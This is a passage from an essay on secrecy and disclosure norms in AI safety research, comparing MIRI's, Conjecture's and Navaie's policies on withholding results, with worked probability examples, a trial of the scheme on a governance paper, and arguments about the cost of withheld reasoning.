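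The policy covers only information that could speed up AGI development, and explicitly excludes damage to the company's reputation. This limit is useful because it stops managers from treating embarrassing information as hazardous.

Conjecture justified its strictness by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. Even if each has a 99% chance, the chance that all do so is 74%. Staff who work on a secret project may therefore tell colleagues only that they are working on one.

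Some of the rules deal with attention hazards. For example, staff may not reveal that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for training AI faster, because doing so might lead others to the technique.

The procedure favours secrecy. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator (Leahy at the time) must justify a refusal. Making private information public requires the agreement of all project members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If each of five members independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block the release of harmless work 41% of the time.

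Conjecture accepted this risk because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. But it consulted outsiders only before publishing, so nobody outside the company checked its decisions to keep something secret. It planned to review its policy every quarter but set no dates for reconsidering individual secrets.

Google has described a more open approach. In a 2019 statement that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, it said it generally shares its research but first reviews how people might abuse it. It considers the likely benefits and harms, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the risk, and makes the final judgment itself. Schuett and colleagues expected that most AI companies had rules like Conjecture's but kept them private. They suggested that an ethics board could write such rules and review individual publications, though how much this would help depends partly on whether the company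 had to follow the board's decisions.

### Navaie's proposal

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to withhold something. His proposal has four levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** the authors release their code, their aggregate results and, where the law allows, their data.
- **Public with redactions:** they remove the dangerous parts and record why.
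- **Controlled access:** they give sensitive material only to vetted people.
- **Delayed release:** they announce at once that the material exists and why they are holding it back, and release it when the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists.

None of these levels lets researchers hide that the work exists. Each restriction needs approval from a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. In a company, the internal safety team can replace the expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but the more serious safety claims still require a named outside reviewer.

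The committee must sign a five-part justification that states who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a milder measure would reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when the committee will reconsider. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction.

A public log then lists the level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has continued past its review date. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

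| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 | Navaie's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Withhold most results | Start a project as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable | Publish |
| Outsiders' role | None specified | Advise before publication | Help decide whether to withhold |
| What the public learns about withheld work | That most research is withheld | That a secrecy policy exists | The kind of material, the level, the names and the review date |
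| Review of each secret | No fixed date | No fixed date | A date or condition |

Navaie's scheme guards against unjustified secrecy much better than against careless publication. The committee meets only when someone proposes a restriction, so an author who wrongly believes a paper is safe can publish it without asking anyone, and the unilateralist's curse remains. A short check with even one colleague from another institution before every publication would catch some of these mistakes.

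Navaie also gives no voting rule for the committee. Suppose that each of three members independently judges wrongly 10% of the time. If all three must approve a restriction, the committee will fail to restrict 27% of dangerous papers and will restrict 0.1% of harmless ones. If two votes are enough, both figures are 2.8%.

### Trying the scheme on a governance paper

Navaie wrote for researchers who test or improve the safety of AI systems. These researchers' sensitive material is often a file of prompts or model weights. Governance papers contain fewer such files and more arguments.

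In a 2024 paper, Kembery argues that existing rules depend on powerful AI needing enormous, visible data centres, and describes five developments that could undermine those rules, including smaller models and training spread across many computers. A developer who wanted to avoid oversight might read the five as a list of options, but regulators need the same list to improve their rules.

A committee would find little reason to restrict this paper and should allow its full publication. The likely misuser is a developer hoping to train a dangerous model unnoticed, but the paper would give such a developer little help because it describes broad trends and relies heavily on published research. Redacting the five developments would also remove the paper's argument.

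Suppose another researcher compared the reporting rules of ten countries and identified the gap that was easiest to exploit. The committee could give the details to the ten regulators, publish the general finding that the rules have gaps, and reconsider publishing the details once the governments had closed the gaps. It would also need to set a deadline for reconsidering, because otherwise a government that never acted could keep the details from voters indefinitely, including voters who might have demanded a repair.

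Readers who saw an entry in the public log about gaps in reporting rules would learn that there was something worth looking for. Navaie thinks researchers can reveal that a restriction exists and the basic reason for it without defeating it. This is more convincing for a large dataset than for an idea, which a skilled reader may be able to reconstruct from a hint. Conjecture avoids the problem by hiding even the number of its secret projects, but outsiders then have nothing to appeal against.

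The procedure also takes time. If three reviewers spent two days each on a restriction, it would take six working days of their time before any appeal. A large institute could spare that, but Kembery's paper began as a master's dissertation, and few students could easily assemble such a committee. The demands are highest for claims used to justify governance decisions, for which Navaie wants a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes.

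Navaie acknowledges that the extra work could favour wealthy organisations, and that one laboratory acting alone would bear burdens its competitors avoided. He suggests that journals, funders and regulators apply the rules to everyone and that funders help researchers with fewer resources. He also warns that organisations might follow the procedure in form only. They could also avoid it by abandoning a paper before it reached a committee, which would leave no log entry and nobody to appeal.

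Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Navaie tried his scoring system on eight published papers to see whether reviewers could apply it consistently, but this did not test the committee or the appeals. He describes the code as a proposal that still needs trials.

### Arguments that nobody can correct

In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. Secret spy flights gave President Dwight Eisenhower reason to doubt this, but he would not publish the evidence, so he could not effectively answer his critics. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown American officials that the United States was well ahead.

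A governance researcher could contribute to a similar mistake by privately telling a ministry that a rival was close to a decisive advance in AI. Someone who knew the rival's programme better could not reply to a memo they had never seen. If the researcher published only the conclusion, readers would have to judge it by the researcher's reputation. The objection to withholding arguments is that doing so prevents criticism that might have shown them to be wrong.

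Supporters of withholding can reply that correction requires capable critics, and that a few with full access may find more errors than a thousand casual readers would. Published work also often gets little scrutiny. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, though the sample is too small to show much more than that such checks are uncommon. MIRI complained in 2018 that even people who had read its papers often misunderstood the purpose of the research.

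This reply depends on who chooses the critics. Authors tend to choose people who share their assumptions and may therefore miss the same mistake. An appeal under Navaie's scheme would bring in new reviewers, but the person appealing would know only what was in the log and would have to argue against a restriction without seeing what it covered.

The reply is most convincing when nobody outside the organisation relies on the withheld argument. If MIRI's secret theory was wrong, it misled mostly MIRI's own researchers. The reply is much less convincing when an author uses a withheld argument to press for a law or a treaty, because the people it would affect cannot test the case for it. Such an author can often publish the reasoning and leave out only the details that would help someone do harm. If the case depends on those details, at least one opponent of the policy should be among those allowed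 to read them.
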